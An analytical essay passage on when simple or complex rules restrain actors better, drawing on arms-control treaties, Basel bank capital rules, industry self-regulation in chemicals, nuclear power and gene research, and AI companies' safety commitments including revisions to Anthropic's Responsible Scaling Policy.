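A vague limit restrains a company more than a clear one only if the penalty is large enough. Suppose a company gains 1 from each unit of a risky activity and could do at most 120 units. Under a clear limit of 100, it stops at 100 as long as the fine is more than 20. If the limit is vague and a court could place it anywhere between 80 and 120 with equal probability, each unit above 80 adds 2.5 percentage points to the chance of a fine. With a fine of 60, each of those units adds 1.5 to the expected fine, which is more than the company gains, so it stops at 80. With a fine of 30, each unit adds only 0.75, so the company goes all the way to 120, while a clear limit would have kept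 it at 100.

Rival states usually have no court to impose a fine. SALT I included a vague line that barred the United States and the Soviet Union from converting launchers for light missiles to hold heavy ones, but it did not define "heavy". The United States announced its own definition, but the Soviet Union did not accept it and went on to deploy the SS-19, which was much larger than the light missile it replaced. Many Americans called this a violation, but that was hard to show from the agreed text.

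*The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)*, from September 2025, makes a similar argument about proposals to ban AI that could cause human extinction. It argues that vague definitions are tolerable for ordinary crimes because society survives the courts' mistakes and the threat of prison keeps most people well away from the line. A ban on dangerous AI would probably rely on fines, which companies can treat as a cost of doing business. The essay compares this to multinationals that stay just within tax law and, by its own guess, get away with about 80% of what the law meant to prevent. It calls for precise limits on dangerous capabilities, such as an AI system's ability to copy itself, and expects companies to find ways around a simple cap on computing power too.

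The tax example also counts against complex rules, since tax codes are among the most detailed rules. Each distinction gives people a reason to shift cases between categories, as banks have done when regulators let them use their own models to measure risk. Chayes and Chayes saw the same danger of loopholes in detailed treaties, and Russia found one in the INF Treaty's exemption for fixed launchers.

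But the naval treaty and SALT I had the opposite problem, because the naval treaty left out cruiser totals and SALT I left out warheads. The 1930 naval treaty closed the cruiser gap by adding detail. Added detail closes a way around a limit when it extends the limit to a substitute, but an exemption usually opens one. Some agreements also include a general ban on schemes that obey the text but defeat its purpose, which brings back some of the vagueness and again needs someone to enforce it.

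### Signs that the gain will disappear

A drafter should first ask how well a substitute can replace what the agreement limits. A cruiser could patrol trade routes but could not fight a battleship, so it could only partly replace one. A missile with three warheads could strike as many targets as three single-warhead missiles, and it needed only one silo. The more fully a substitute replaces the limited item, and the less it costs, the more activity will shift to it.

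It is also a bad sign if negotiators tried and failed to include the substitute, or if one party is already building it. Both were true of cruisers in 1922 and of missiles with several warheads in 1972. When a programme already exists, the drafter should compare the agreement with what would have happened without it, since the limit may have neither caused the substitute's growth nor slowed it.

The drafter of a minimum requirement should compare it with what companies already do. In Laufer and colleagues' model, every harmful minimum was below the level of safety that the companies reached without a rule. If such a minimum covers only one of several companies that contribute to safety, the others may do less.

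Other signs appear only after the agreement takes effect. If everyone builds right up to the limit, as the navies did with 10,000-ton cruisers, the limit is affecting what they do, but they may just have shifted their effort elsewhere. Total spending is a better guide to whether they did. Japan's naval budget fell and stayed down, which suggests that much of the effort stopped. If AI companies agreed to limit pretraining, outsiders would similarly need to know what the companies spent on all stages of training, because the companies could shift their effort to the later stages.

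A drafter can leave some gaps for a later agreement. Cruisers took years to build and were easy to count, so the naval powers could still cap them eight years later. A gap that allowed missiles with several separately aimed warheads was harder to close later. Before the United States first flight-tested such a missile in 1968, it and the Soviet Union could have banned the tests and checked compliance by watching each other's launches from a distance. After the tests succeeded, either country could put the new warheads inside existing missiles, where satellites could not count them.

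## What happened when banks were given both simple and complex rules?

Bank regulation comes closer to a fair test of simple and complex rules than the 1972 missile talks, which nobody can rerun with a limit on warheads. Regulators have used both kinds of rule for the same purpose, and in Germany some companies had loans under both in the same year.

The rules concern a bank's capital, the money that comes from its owners rather than from depositors and other lenders. A bank that has lent £100, using £8 of capital and £92 of borrowed money, can lose £8 and still repay everyone it owes. Owners often want less capital than would be safe for the public, because deposit insurance and government rescues shift part of the loss from a bad loan onto other people, while the owners keep the profit from a good one. Regulators therefore set a minimum amount of capital that each bank must have.

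### One loan under each rule

Suppose a bank lends £100 to a company with no credit rating. The bank estimates that the company has a 0.38% chance of defaulting within a year.

The simplest rule is the leverage ratio, which divides a bank's capital by its total assets. At a minimum of 3%, a bank needs £3 of capital for every £100 of assets, whether those assets are government bonds or loans to companies on the edge of bankruptcy.

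Basel I, an international agreement of 1988, gave each broad class of asset a fixed risk weight and required banks to hold capital equal to 8% of the weighted total. Company loans had a weight of 100%, so a £100 loan needed £8 of capital. Mortgages had a weight of 50%, so a £100 mortgage needed £4. Haldane and Madouros (2012) point out in *The dog and the frisbee* that the agreement was only 30 pages long and a banker could do the sums by hand. But a bank could replace a loan to a sound company with a loan to a shaky one that paid more interest, without having to hold more capital. Worries about this led to Basel II in 2004, which ran to 347 pages.

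Basel II gave banks two options. Under the simpler one, the capital for a £100 company loan ranged from £1.60 to £12 depending on the borrower's credit rating, and was £8 if there was no rating. Under the other, a bank used its own models to estimate each borrower's chance of default, once supervisors had approved them. In the basic version of this approach, a formula turned the estimate into a capital requirement:

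1. It works out how many loans of this kind would default in a year so bad that it should come only once in a thousand. For loans with a 0.38% chance of default, the answer is about 8.3%.
2. It assumes that the bank loses 45% of each loan that defaults, which comes to £3.75 for every £100 lent.
3. It subtracts the £0.17 that the bank should expect to lose in an average year, leaving £3.58.
4. It multiplies this by about 1.37, because a loan that lasts two and a half years can go bad later, and adds a further 6%. The result is £5.19.

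| Rule | Capital for the £100 loan | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage ratio of 3% | £3 | Nothing about the borrower |
| Basel I | £8 | A different class of asset |
| Basel II, credit ratings | £8 | A rating, which could move it to between £1.60 and £12 |
| Basel II, internal model | £5.19 | The bank's own estimate: about £1.90 at 0.06%, £6.09 at 0.54% |

Of these rules, only the internal model lets a bank lower its requirement by changing its opinion of the borrower.

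### Why ignoring information can help

Even an honest bank may estimate risk badly. Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2014), in *Taking uncertainty seriously*, a study published by the Bank of England, start from a standard result in statistics:

prediction error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is how far a method's predictions are from the truth on average. Variance is how much the predictions would change if the method were fitted to a different sample of data. Noise is the part of the outcome that no method can predict. A simple method usually has more bias because it leaves out relevant facts, while a complex one can have more variance because it fits chance patterns in its data.

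As an invented example, suppose that on average 2% of a certain kind of loan default each year, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. One rule always assumes 3%. Its bias is 1 and its variance is zero, so its mean squared error, leaving out the noise, is 1. A second rule averages the default rates of the last n years. It has no bias, but its variance is 16/n, so with five years of data its error is 3.2. The two rules are equally accurate with 16 years of data, and the second is more accurate with more than that. If the first rule assumed 5% instead, its error would be 9, and the second rule would be more accurate with only two years of data.

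The example treats each year as independent. Defaults tend to cluster in recessions, so a real model would need more years of data than this. But very old data can mislead if the economy has changed.

Aikman and colleagues give an example in which forecasters try to recover the underlying curve, a cubic, from 30 noisy temperature readings. A tenth-degree curve can follow the readings more closely than a quadratic, but the quadratic predicts the true curve better, even though it is too simple to match it. In an investment study they cite, splitting money equally between 25 assets did better than a formula for the ideal portfolio unless the investor had more than 250 years of data.

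### A hundred thousand years of lending

Aikman and colleagues tested capital rules in the same way, using default rates on corporate bonds from 1920 to 2011. They joined ten-year stretches of the data at random to make 100 artificial histories, each 100,000 years long. An imaginary bank lent to companies in the same proportions as four large British banks. Its internal model estimated default rates from the previous five years, the shortest period that Basel II allowed.

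They counted how often a year's losses exceeded the required capital. The internal-model rule aims for one year in a thousand.

| Loans | Internal model | Basel I | Basel II, credit ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole portfolio | 1% of years | None | None |
| Rated B (risky) | 1.9% | 1.2% | None |
| Rated CCC to C (riskiest) | 6.4% | 30% | 18.7% |

For the whole portfolio, the internal model failed ten times as often as it should have. It also required only about two-thirds as much capital as the simpler rules, but that doesn't fully explain its worse performance. When the researchers scaled down the simpler ratings-based rule to require the same average amount of capital as the model, the rule still did better.

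The model relied on too short a history. After five calm years, the last crisis dropped out of its data and the capital requirement fell, so it was low when the next crisis hit. That crisis then pushed the requirement above what the bank needed. On B-rated loans, the model required more capital than Basel I on average and still failed more often.

For the riskiest loans, the ranking reversed, and the model did better because it required two to three times as much capital. The simple rule's flat £8 was far too little for companies that defaulted so often, so its bias mattered more than the model's variance. These loans were a small share of the big British banks' company lending, about 98% of which was to borrowers rated B or higher.

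Aikman and colleagues also found two ways to repair the model. One was to use about 20 years of data, which let it meet its target of one failure in a thousand. The other was a floor that kept the estimated default rate for each rating at or above half its historical average. With this floor, the model had no failures on loans rated from AA to B and generally needed less capital than the simpler rules.

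The headline comparison makes Basel II look slightly worse than it should, because the researchers removed a floor of 0.03% that the real rule contained. Restoring it improved the model's results considerably for the safer loans. But the simulation also favoured the model by assuming that the bank never tried to get a low result.

### Which banks failed in the crisis?

Aikman and colleagues then looked at 116 banks that each had more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006. By the end of 2009, 42 had failed, counting those that survived only with heavy government support. The researchers asked which figures from 2006 would have identified the banks that failed.

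The best cut-off for the leverage ratio was 4.15%. About 74% of the banks that later failed were below it, but so were 35% of those that survived, a gap of 39 percentage points. Weighting assets by their supposed risk, as Basel I did, made the ratio a worse predictor of failure, with a gap of only about 22 points at the best cut-off.

The Swiss bank UBS, which needed a rescue, had a leverage ratio of 1.7%. The American bank Wachovia had a ratio of 5.6% and would have passed a test of leverage alone, although its risky mortgage lending contributed to its failure. A short series of yes-or-no questions about a bank's leverage, market value and loan funding correctly identified 82% of the banks that failed, but wrongly flagged half of those that survived. When the researchers built similar series using data from some of the banks and tested them on the others, the questions worked about as well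 as a standard statistical model that used the same information.

The leverage ratio was less informative for American banks, which already had to meet a legal minimum for it. A measure can become less useful as a warning once people have a reason to manage it, so the leverage ratio may not predict as well now that regulators everywhere use it.

### What German banks reported

The worst problem with internal models may be that the bank supplies the risk estimate and benefits when it is low. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, could measure this because of how Germany introduced Basel II in 2007. Of the 1,603 banks they studied, 45 chose internal models. Those banks moved their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved each model. The banks also estimated default risk for loans they had not yet moved, but those estimates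 did not affect required capital.

A company might therefore have loans from two banks in the same year. Both banks estimated the chance that the company would default within a year, but only one bank's estimate affected its own capital. The estimates that affected capital were 22 to 29% lower.

The banks' risk estimates for loans under the new system were also too low compared with actual defaults. From 2008 to 2012, banks estimated an average default risk of 1.76% for these loans, and 2.59% defaulted. For loans not yet moved to the new system, the same banks estimated 2.62%, and 2.17% defaulted. The financial crisis should have affected both groups, so it doesn't easily explain why banks underestimated defaults only for loans under the new system. In an earlier version of the study, Behn and colleagues estimated that banks understated default risk by 0.5 to 1 percentage points.

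Banks understated risk most where doing so saved the most capital. The formula is steepest for very safe borrowers, so a small cut in their estimated risk lowers the requirement a lot. For the safest quarter of loans, banks reported an average default risk of 0.06%, while the actual default rate was 0.53%. They needed £1.90 of capital for every £100 lent without collateral, when the actual rate would have required £6.10. For the riskiest quarter, the figures were £13.50 and £14.30. Banks that were short of capital also reported lower risks than stronger banks for the same company in the same year. Using actual default rates would have raised the capital requirement for all these unsecured loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

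The banks seem to have known they were understating risk, since they charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer, even when the borrower was the same. However, the researchers could work out interest rates for only a small share of the loans. The understatement was greatest for new loans made after the reform. Banks did not suddenly cut their risk estimates when a portfolio moved to the new system, and supervisors would have noticed if they had.

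The mismatch between required capital and actual losses could have more innocent explanations. If several banks compete for a borrower, the one with the most optimistic model may win, so it will end up with loans whose risk it has underestimated. Supervisors also discouraged banks from overruling an approved model, which might have kept bad estimates in use. But the mismatch grew when banks had more freedom to set their own figures. Behn and colleagues think that banks took advantage of this discretion, though they do not accuse them of fraud. They also do not claim that the reform did more harm than good, since it may have directed loans to better uses.

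The models were slightly better at identifying which borrowers would default than the models for loans still waiting to move. But a bank could rank its borrowers correctly and still report all of them as safer than they were. In terms of the error formula, the incentive added bias to a rule whose main advantage was supposed to be low bias.

### Where risk weights did better

Other studies of bank failure give more support to complex measures. *Capital Ratios as Predictors of Bank Failure* (Estrella, Park and Peristiani, 2000) examined American commercial banks between 1989 and 1993. Over one or two years, the leverage ratio predicted failure about as well as the risk-weighted ratio did. So did an even simpler measure, capital divided by the bank's gross revenue. Over longer periods, the risk-weighted ratio was the better predictor. This makes sense if risky loans take time to go bad. A bank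 that is about to fail usually has little capital by any measure, while one that will fail in three years may still look healthy unless the measure accounts for how risky its loans are.

*Predicting bank failures* (Yang, 2016) studied 417 American bank failures between 2008 and 2012. The leverage ratio predicted failure better than the risk-weighted ratio for large banks. Both ratios helped predict failure for small banks, but the risk-weighted ratio was the better predictor. This would explain part of the disagreement, because Aikman and colleagues looked only at very large banks. According to Yang, even Haldane and Madouros, who argued strongly for simpler regulation, found in one analysis of American failures that the risk-weighted ratio was a significant predictor and the leverage ratio was not.

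None of this supports internal models. Estrella and colleagues used Basel I's risk weights, as Aikman and colleagues did in their test on real banks, so both studies compared a very simple rule with a fairly simple one. The evidence against the most complex rule comes from the simulation and from Germany.

An essay on the economics website VoxEU opposes the leverage ratio on principle. It compares a single ratio for every bank to a single height for every sea wall, which would be too low on some coasts and wastefully high on others. It also argues that a bank can get around the ratio simply by making riskier loans. Estrella and colleagues expected banks constrained by a leverage limit to sell safe assets such as government bonds, which are easy to sell but require as much capital under the limit as any other asset. The essay recommends keeping risk weights, raising capital requirements a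 lot, and using the leverage ratio only as a warning sign.

The point about raising requirements is hard to dispute, because a simple rule set at the wrong level can do worse than a well-calibrated complex one. Basel I was simple, but Aikman and colleagues agree that it left banks with dangerously little capital before the crisis.

### Keeping both

After the crisis, regulators kept risk weights and added the leverage ratio as a backstop. Under the new agreement, Basel III, a bank needs high-quality capital equal to at least 6% of its risk-weighted assets and at least 3% of its total exposure, which includes some commitments that don't appear among its assets. It has to meet both limits. If w is the average risk weight, the leverage ratio is the stricter of the two whenever

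6% × w < 3%, or w < 50%.

Take a bank with £1,000 of assets and no other commitments. If the true average risk weight of its assets is 70%, it needs £42 of capital. If it understated its risks until the average fell to 20%, the risk-based requirement would drop to £12, but the leverage ratio would still require £30. Understating the average below 50% therefore doesn't reduce the capital it needs any further. A bank that moves from government bonds into speculative loans raises its average weight, and above 50% it needs more capital. Each rule therefore limits the easiest way around the other. Basel III also adds a buffer to the risk-based requirement, which lowers the average weight at which the two requirements are equal to about 35%.

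Banks can still gain from gaming the rules despite the backstop. A bank that reported an average weight of 50% when the true figure was 70% would still save £12. Regulators later agreed on further limits, including a higher minimum for estimated default risk and a cap on how far a bank's models could reduce its total requirement below the simpler method's result.

A backstop ratio can also be used to decide when to close a bank. Estrella and colleagues distinguish the amount of capital a healthy bank should have from the much lower amount at which it is no longer viable. Since 1991, American law has required supervisors to shut down a bank whose capital falls below a set critical level. A simple ratio suits this purpose because it takes little time or effort to calculate and is about as accurate as a complex one over short periods. The complex ratio is more useful for deciding how much capital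 a healthy bank needs because it is more accurate over longer periods.

American regulators are still adjusting the complex part. In March 2026, three agencies proposed new capital rules and withdrew a plan from 2023, according to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). In June, large banks were preparing their final requests for changes, according to The News International's *US banks to make final push on capital rule changes* (2026). On 30 September, the Federal Reserve (2026), the US central bank, finalised changes to its stress test. The test uses models to estimate how banks would cope with a severe recession, and it helps to set their required capital.

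The Federal Reserve will now average the stress test's results over two years and invite public comment on its models and scenarios every year (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). If the errors in the two years were independent, averaging would halve the variance, but the requirement would also respond more slowly when a bank's risks changed. Publishing more about the models lets outsiders find mistakes, but it may also help banks choose assets whose risks the models underestimate.

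### A regulator with the power to close a bank

Rival states and AI companies can't copy this arrangement directly, because banks answer to a regulator with legal powers, and parties to a safety agreement may have nobody with such powers over them. German supervisors could inspect a bank's models, refuse to approve them and demand data on every large loan. American supervisors can close a bank.

German banks understated their risks even though supervisors had approved each model, so we should expect at least as much understatement under an agreement that lets each party assess its own danger with no outside check. But the leverage ratio also depends on legal powers. It is easy to calculate because banks must already publish accounts, and it works as a trigger because someone has the legal power to act on it.

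Banking also has far more data than AI safety. Aikman and colleagues had 92 years of default rates, and Behn and colleagues had more than 200,000 yearly observations of loans under internal models. Each loan's outcome is clear after a year, so anyone with the records can eventually compare a bank's estimates with the results. Nobody has a comparable record of catastrophes caused by AI. With so little data, a complex formula for predicting them would have very high variance, which favours a simple rule. But the lack of data also makes it hard to know where to set the rule's limit, and a badly placed limit has a large bias.

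Capital also has an advantage over most safety limits because it absorbs losses whatever their cause. £3 of capital covers £3 of losses from a recession, a fraud or a kind of loan nobody had worried about. A cap on missiles or training compute reduces only the danger from the thing it caps.

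## What happens when an industry writes its own safety rules?

Many of the safety rules that AI companies follow have had no supervisor, unlike the rules for the German banks that understated their risks. The companies wrote the rules, judged whether they had kept them, and could change them. Chemical makers, nuclear power companies and biologists had tried something similar before. Their rules ranged from a ban on two kinds of experiment to inspections that took twenty people more than a month, and the simplest rules did not always work best.

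### A hundred practices and no targets

In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. During the 1980s, the share of Americans who viewed the chemical industry favourably fell from 30% to 14%. Unless they lived near a plant, people made little distinction between chemical companies. In 1989, the industry's US trade association responded with a code of conduct called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt.

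King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe a code with ten principles and more than 100 management practices. The practices specified actions rather than results. A member had to pursue "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", but it chose how much to reduce, and it could comply by phasing out a toxic solvent or by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The industry association could expel a company that ignored the code but had never done so. One of the association's board members called this a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". In Kaplow's terms, the code was a long list of standards, and each company decided for itself what they required and whether it had met them.

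King and Lenox tested whether members cut pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used data on the toxic emissions that American plants must report to the government, covering 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of its size in the same line of business.

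Large, well-known and relatively dirty companies were more likely to belong to the programme. Members improved no faster than non-members, and in the main comparison they improved more slowly. That gap was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies, but few companies joined or left, so there was little data for this second test. Emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half over the decade. The decline sped up after 1990, but only among companies outside the programme.

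The comparison would make Responsible Care look less effective than it is if companies joined because they were finding it hard to cut pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, therefore looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. An earlier version of their work, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey may push the whole company to join, but it shouldn't directly change what a Dow plant in Louisiana emits. If the Louisiana plant becomes cleaner after Dow joins for that reason, the programme probably caused the improvement.

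Across 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, membership in Responsible Care raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of that decline. An earlier version of the study, with a smaller sample, found that members polluted 7 to 9% more for their size in some tests and about the same as non-members in others. The evidence that Responsible Care failed to reduce pollution is therefore stronger than the evidence that it increased pollution.

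King and Lenox suggest that a code could do harm because membership made careful and careless companies look alike, which gave the careless ones some protection from campaigners and lawsuits.

The programme had more success with accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), a companion study, found that membership substantially reduced them. This may be because an explosion damages the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms other people. A company would then have good reason to copy other members' methods of preventing explosions, even if nobody required it to.

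Responsible Care lacked targets, outside checks and penalties, so we can't tell from its pollution record which of the three mattered most. In 2005, the association made outside certification compulsory, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective schemes rely on outside pressure and clear, impartial checks.

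### Grades for nuclear plants

The American nuclear industry also wrote detailed rules for itself that depend on judgement, and they seem to have worked. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company licensed to run a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to it ever since.

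The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011) studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. At the time, INPO inspected each of 66 sites every two years. A team of about 20 people, most of them on loan from the industry, spent two weeks at the plant and several more preparing and writing up the results. They looked at how staff ran the plant, trained for emergencies and dealt with mistakes. INPO avoided checklists because it didn't want managers to think that ticking boxes was enough.

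Each site received a grade from 1, the best, to 5. About 40% of sites got a 1, and 10 to 15% got a 3 or 4. Once a year, INPO's president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain why on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, and no site had received one since the late 1980s.

The grades also affected what the companies paid for insurance, because an insurer they owned together charged less for sites with good grades. The insurer expected its customers to belong to INPO, and its board would quickly have discussed dropping any company that left INPO.

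The companies accepted all this because an accident at one plant would damage every other company's reputation. But a shared reputation isn't enough by itself. Suppose one company can save 5 by skipping maintenance, which adds one percentage point to the chance of an accident that would cost each of the 26 companies 100. Its own expected loss rises by only 1, so it gains 4. The other 25 companies' combined expected loss rises by 25, so they have a strong reason to police the company, but it has little reason to behave well unless they do. An insurance surcharge of more than 4 would make skipping maintenance unprofitable. Chemical companies also shared a reputation, and executives of leading firms pressed the laggards at industry meetings, but they had no independent grades and no surcharge.

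INPO first showed its power at Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. From late 1984, its inspectors reported widespread safety problems there, including staff asleep on the job. INPO's concerns led the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, to shut the plant down. When the owner proposed a plan to restart it, a panel convened by INPO condemned the plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

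The regulator's legal powers were essential to this. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), INPO says that if it learns of a violation of federal rules that a plant's owner hasn't reported, it must make sure the regulator finds out. The political scientist Joseph Rees, whose work King and Lenox cite, called the regulator a "gorilla in the closet". Federal rules also set a legal minimum, and INPO's finer judgements apply on top of it.

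Over INPO's first thirty years, emergency reactor shutdowns became much rarer and workers' exposure to radiation fell. The oil spill commission gives INPO part of the credit, but INPO's effect is hard to isolate. Every operator joined, so researchers can't compare members with non-members as they did for chemicals, and the regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has criticised INPO for not inspecting some plants rigorously enough and has asked whether it can be impartial when the industry pays for it. Outsiders can't easily check these concerns because INPO keeps its reports confidential, arguing that plant staff wouldn't otherwise speak frankly.

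Despite these doubts, INPO is the best counterexample to a general preference for simple rules. Checking Peach Bottom against a short list of required equipment would not have revealed that staff were sleeping on duty.

INPO's success would be hard to copy, however. The commission warned that oil companies use varied, fast-changing technology that they don't want competitors to see, while nuclear companies ran a few known designs at fixed sites. AI companies are more like the oil companies in both respects and don't insure one another, although there are far fewer AI companies than oil companies.

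### A moratorium on gene splicing

Biologists started with a much simpler rule. In the early 1970s, they learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria, and some worried that this could create a new disease. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter that asked researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would put DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, into a form that could copy itself in bacteria.

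No law backed the request, but as far as anyone knows, scientists kept to it. The moratorium was short, any biologist could tell which experiments were on the list, and few laboratories had the skills to do them. Scientists also gain little from an experiment they don't publish, and publishing would have exposed the breach. An AI company, by contrast, can profit from a model that it uses only internally.

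In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the moratorium with precautions that increased with the risk. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned this agreement into detailed guidelines in 1976. The guidelines set four levels of laboratory containment, from ordinary good practice to sealed facilities, required specially weakened bacteria for riskier work, and still banned some experiments. A laboratory that broke the guidelines could lose its funding.

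The added detail soon led to a breach. In 1977, researchers in San Francisco copied a rat's insulin gene using carrier DNA that an NIH committee had approved but the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the material and started again with a different carrier. A moratorium would have left no distinction between approval and certification for anyone to miss, but it would also have prevented the insulin research. The NIH could relax the guidelines step by step as evidence grew that the work was safer than people had feared, and it began to do so in 1978.

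| Scheme | Clarity of the rules | Who checked | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, before 2005 | Many practices, no targets | Each company checked itself | Pressure from other members, but no expulsions |
| INPO | Detailed, and dependent on judgement | INPO staff and people from other plants | Higher premiums, lost jobs or a shutdown |
| DNA moratorium, 1974–75 | Two kinds of experiment | Other scientists, once results appeared | Damage to a scientist's reputation |
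| NIH guidelines, from 1976 | Detailed levels of containment | Local committees and the NIH | Possible loss of funding |

Someone other than the person bound by a rule had a good chance of seeing a breach under INPO and both sets of rules for DNA research, but not under Responsible Care or most of the AI companies' early promises.

### Promises in Washington and Seoul

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments at the White House, and nine more had signed up a year later. Outsiders could check some of these commitments, such as the promise to publish a report on each significant new public model, but people could still dispute whether a company had kept them. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 but didn't publish a report on it until some weeks later, saying the first release had been experimental.

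Other commitments were much harder to check. The companies promised to invest in "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but did not say how much protection would be enough. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was a little over half, although OpenAI reached 83%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Those companies may have protected their weights and had good reason to keep the details secret, but the public couldn't tell whether they had kept their promise.

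In May 2024, 16 AI companies made safety commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define in it the level of risk it considered intolerable. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. Anyone could check whether a company had met the deadline, and several plainly missed it. The second promise was more important, but it depended on a threshold that each company would set and measure for itself.

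### How Anthropic's policy changed

The AI company Anthropic had published a framework of this kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It consisted of if-then commitments. For example, if a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL.

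PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* (2026) quotes a clause from Anthropic's original policy, which said its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards fell behind. The next major version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), still committed the company to neither train nor release a model that could cause a catastrophe until its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

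Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to the policy. Together with its explanation of the 2026 rewrite, the log shows three commitments that became looser:

| Date | Earlier commitment | Looser version | Anthropic's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Test models every three months | Test them every six months | To avoid rushed, lower-quality tests |
| May 2025 | ASL-3 security excludes only the most sophisticated insiders working for a state | It excludes all sophisticated insiders and all those working for a state | A "minor revision" |
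| February 2026 | Pause if safeguards fall behind | Pursue public goals that are not binding | Unclear thresholds, little government action, and safeguards too hard for one company alone |

The first change came after Anthropic finished a round of tests three days past the deadline. The delay hardly mattered, but Anthropic could be held to the deadline only because the policy gave a number. The same review found a more serious gap. In one area, the tests were not designed to show that a model had the required safety margin, which was meant to cover a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic said its methods couldn't predict this with confidence, and revised the policy to acknowledge the problem.

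The timing of the second change is more troubling. Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025 and put ASL-3 safeguards into use the same month. It looks as though the company changed the standard just as it had to meet it, although the timing doesn't prove that Anthropic would have failed the earlier version.

Before the third change, the policy clearly required a pause, but it was unclear what would trigger one. Anthropic (2026) said when it announced version 3.0 that the thresholds had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models could pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing these tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models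 are already available. Anthropic introduced safeguards as a precaution, but found that its uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

Anthropic also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation and the difficulty of meeting the highest safety levels alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels loosely to make them easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

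People disagree about how firm the old promise was. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026) describes it as a commitment to pause. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity, points out that the company could always revise the policy, and that the text specifically allowed for this if rivals didn't make similar commitments. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving people a stronger impression. A commenter on the same post recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that Anthropic had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient.

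The policy did affect what Anthropic built. To meet the ASL-3 standard, the company developed filters that block dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons, and it kept them after the rewrite. Some later changes also made the policy stricter or easier to check. Version 3.0 requires Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months and, in some circumstances, to have outside experts review it. In April 2026, Anthropic let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's board, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

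Anyone can see whether a risk report has appeared, but Anthropic still makes the main judgements in it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, claims that severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". Misalignment here means that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The company's public goals also combine things outsiders can check with judgements it makes itself. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic aimed to become, by January 2027, at least as good at finding ways around its own safeguards as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. It made the comparison itself and declared the goal complete in October 2026.

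The thresholds remained hard to apply after the rewrite. One of them concerns AI that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two documents that Anthropic dated a day apart in November 2026. In a report on its new model Claude Mythos 5.2, the company said it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". In a securities filing, it said that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because only the first is about a particular model. But a rival or a regulator with only the policy's text could not have reached either conclusion.

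### Promises that depend on rivals

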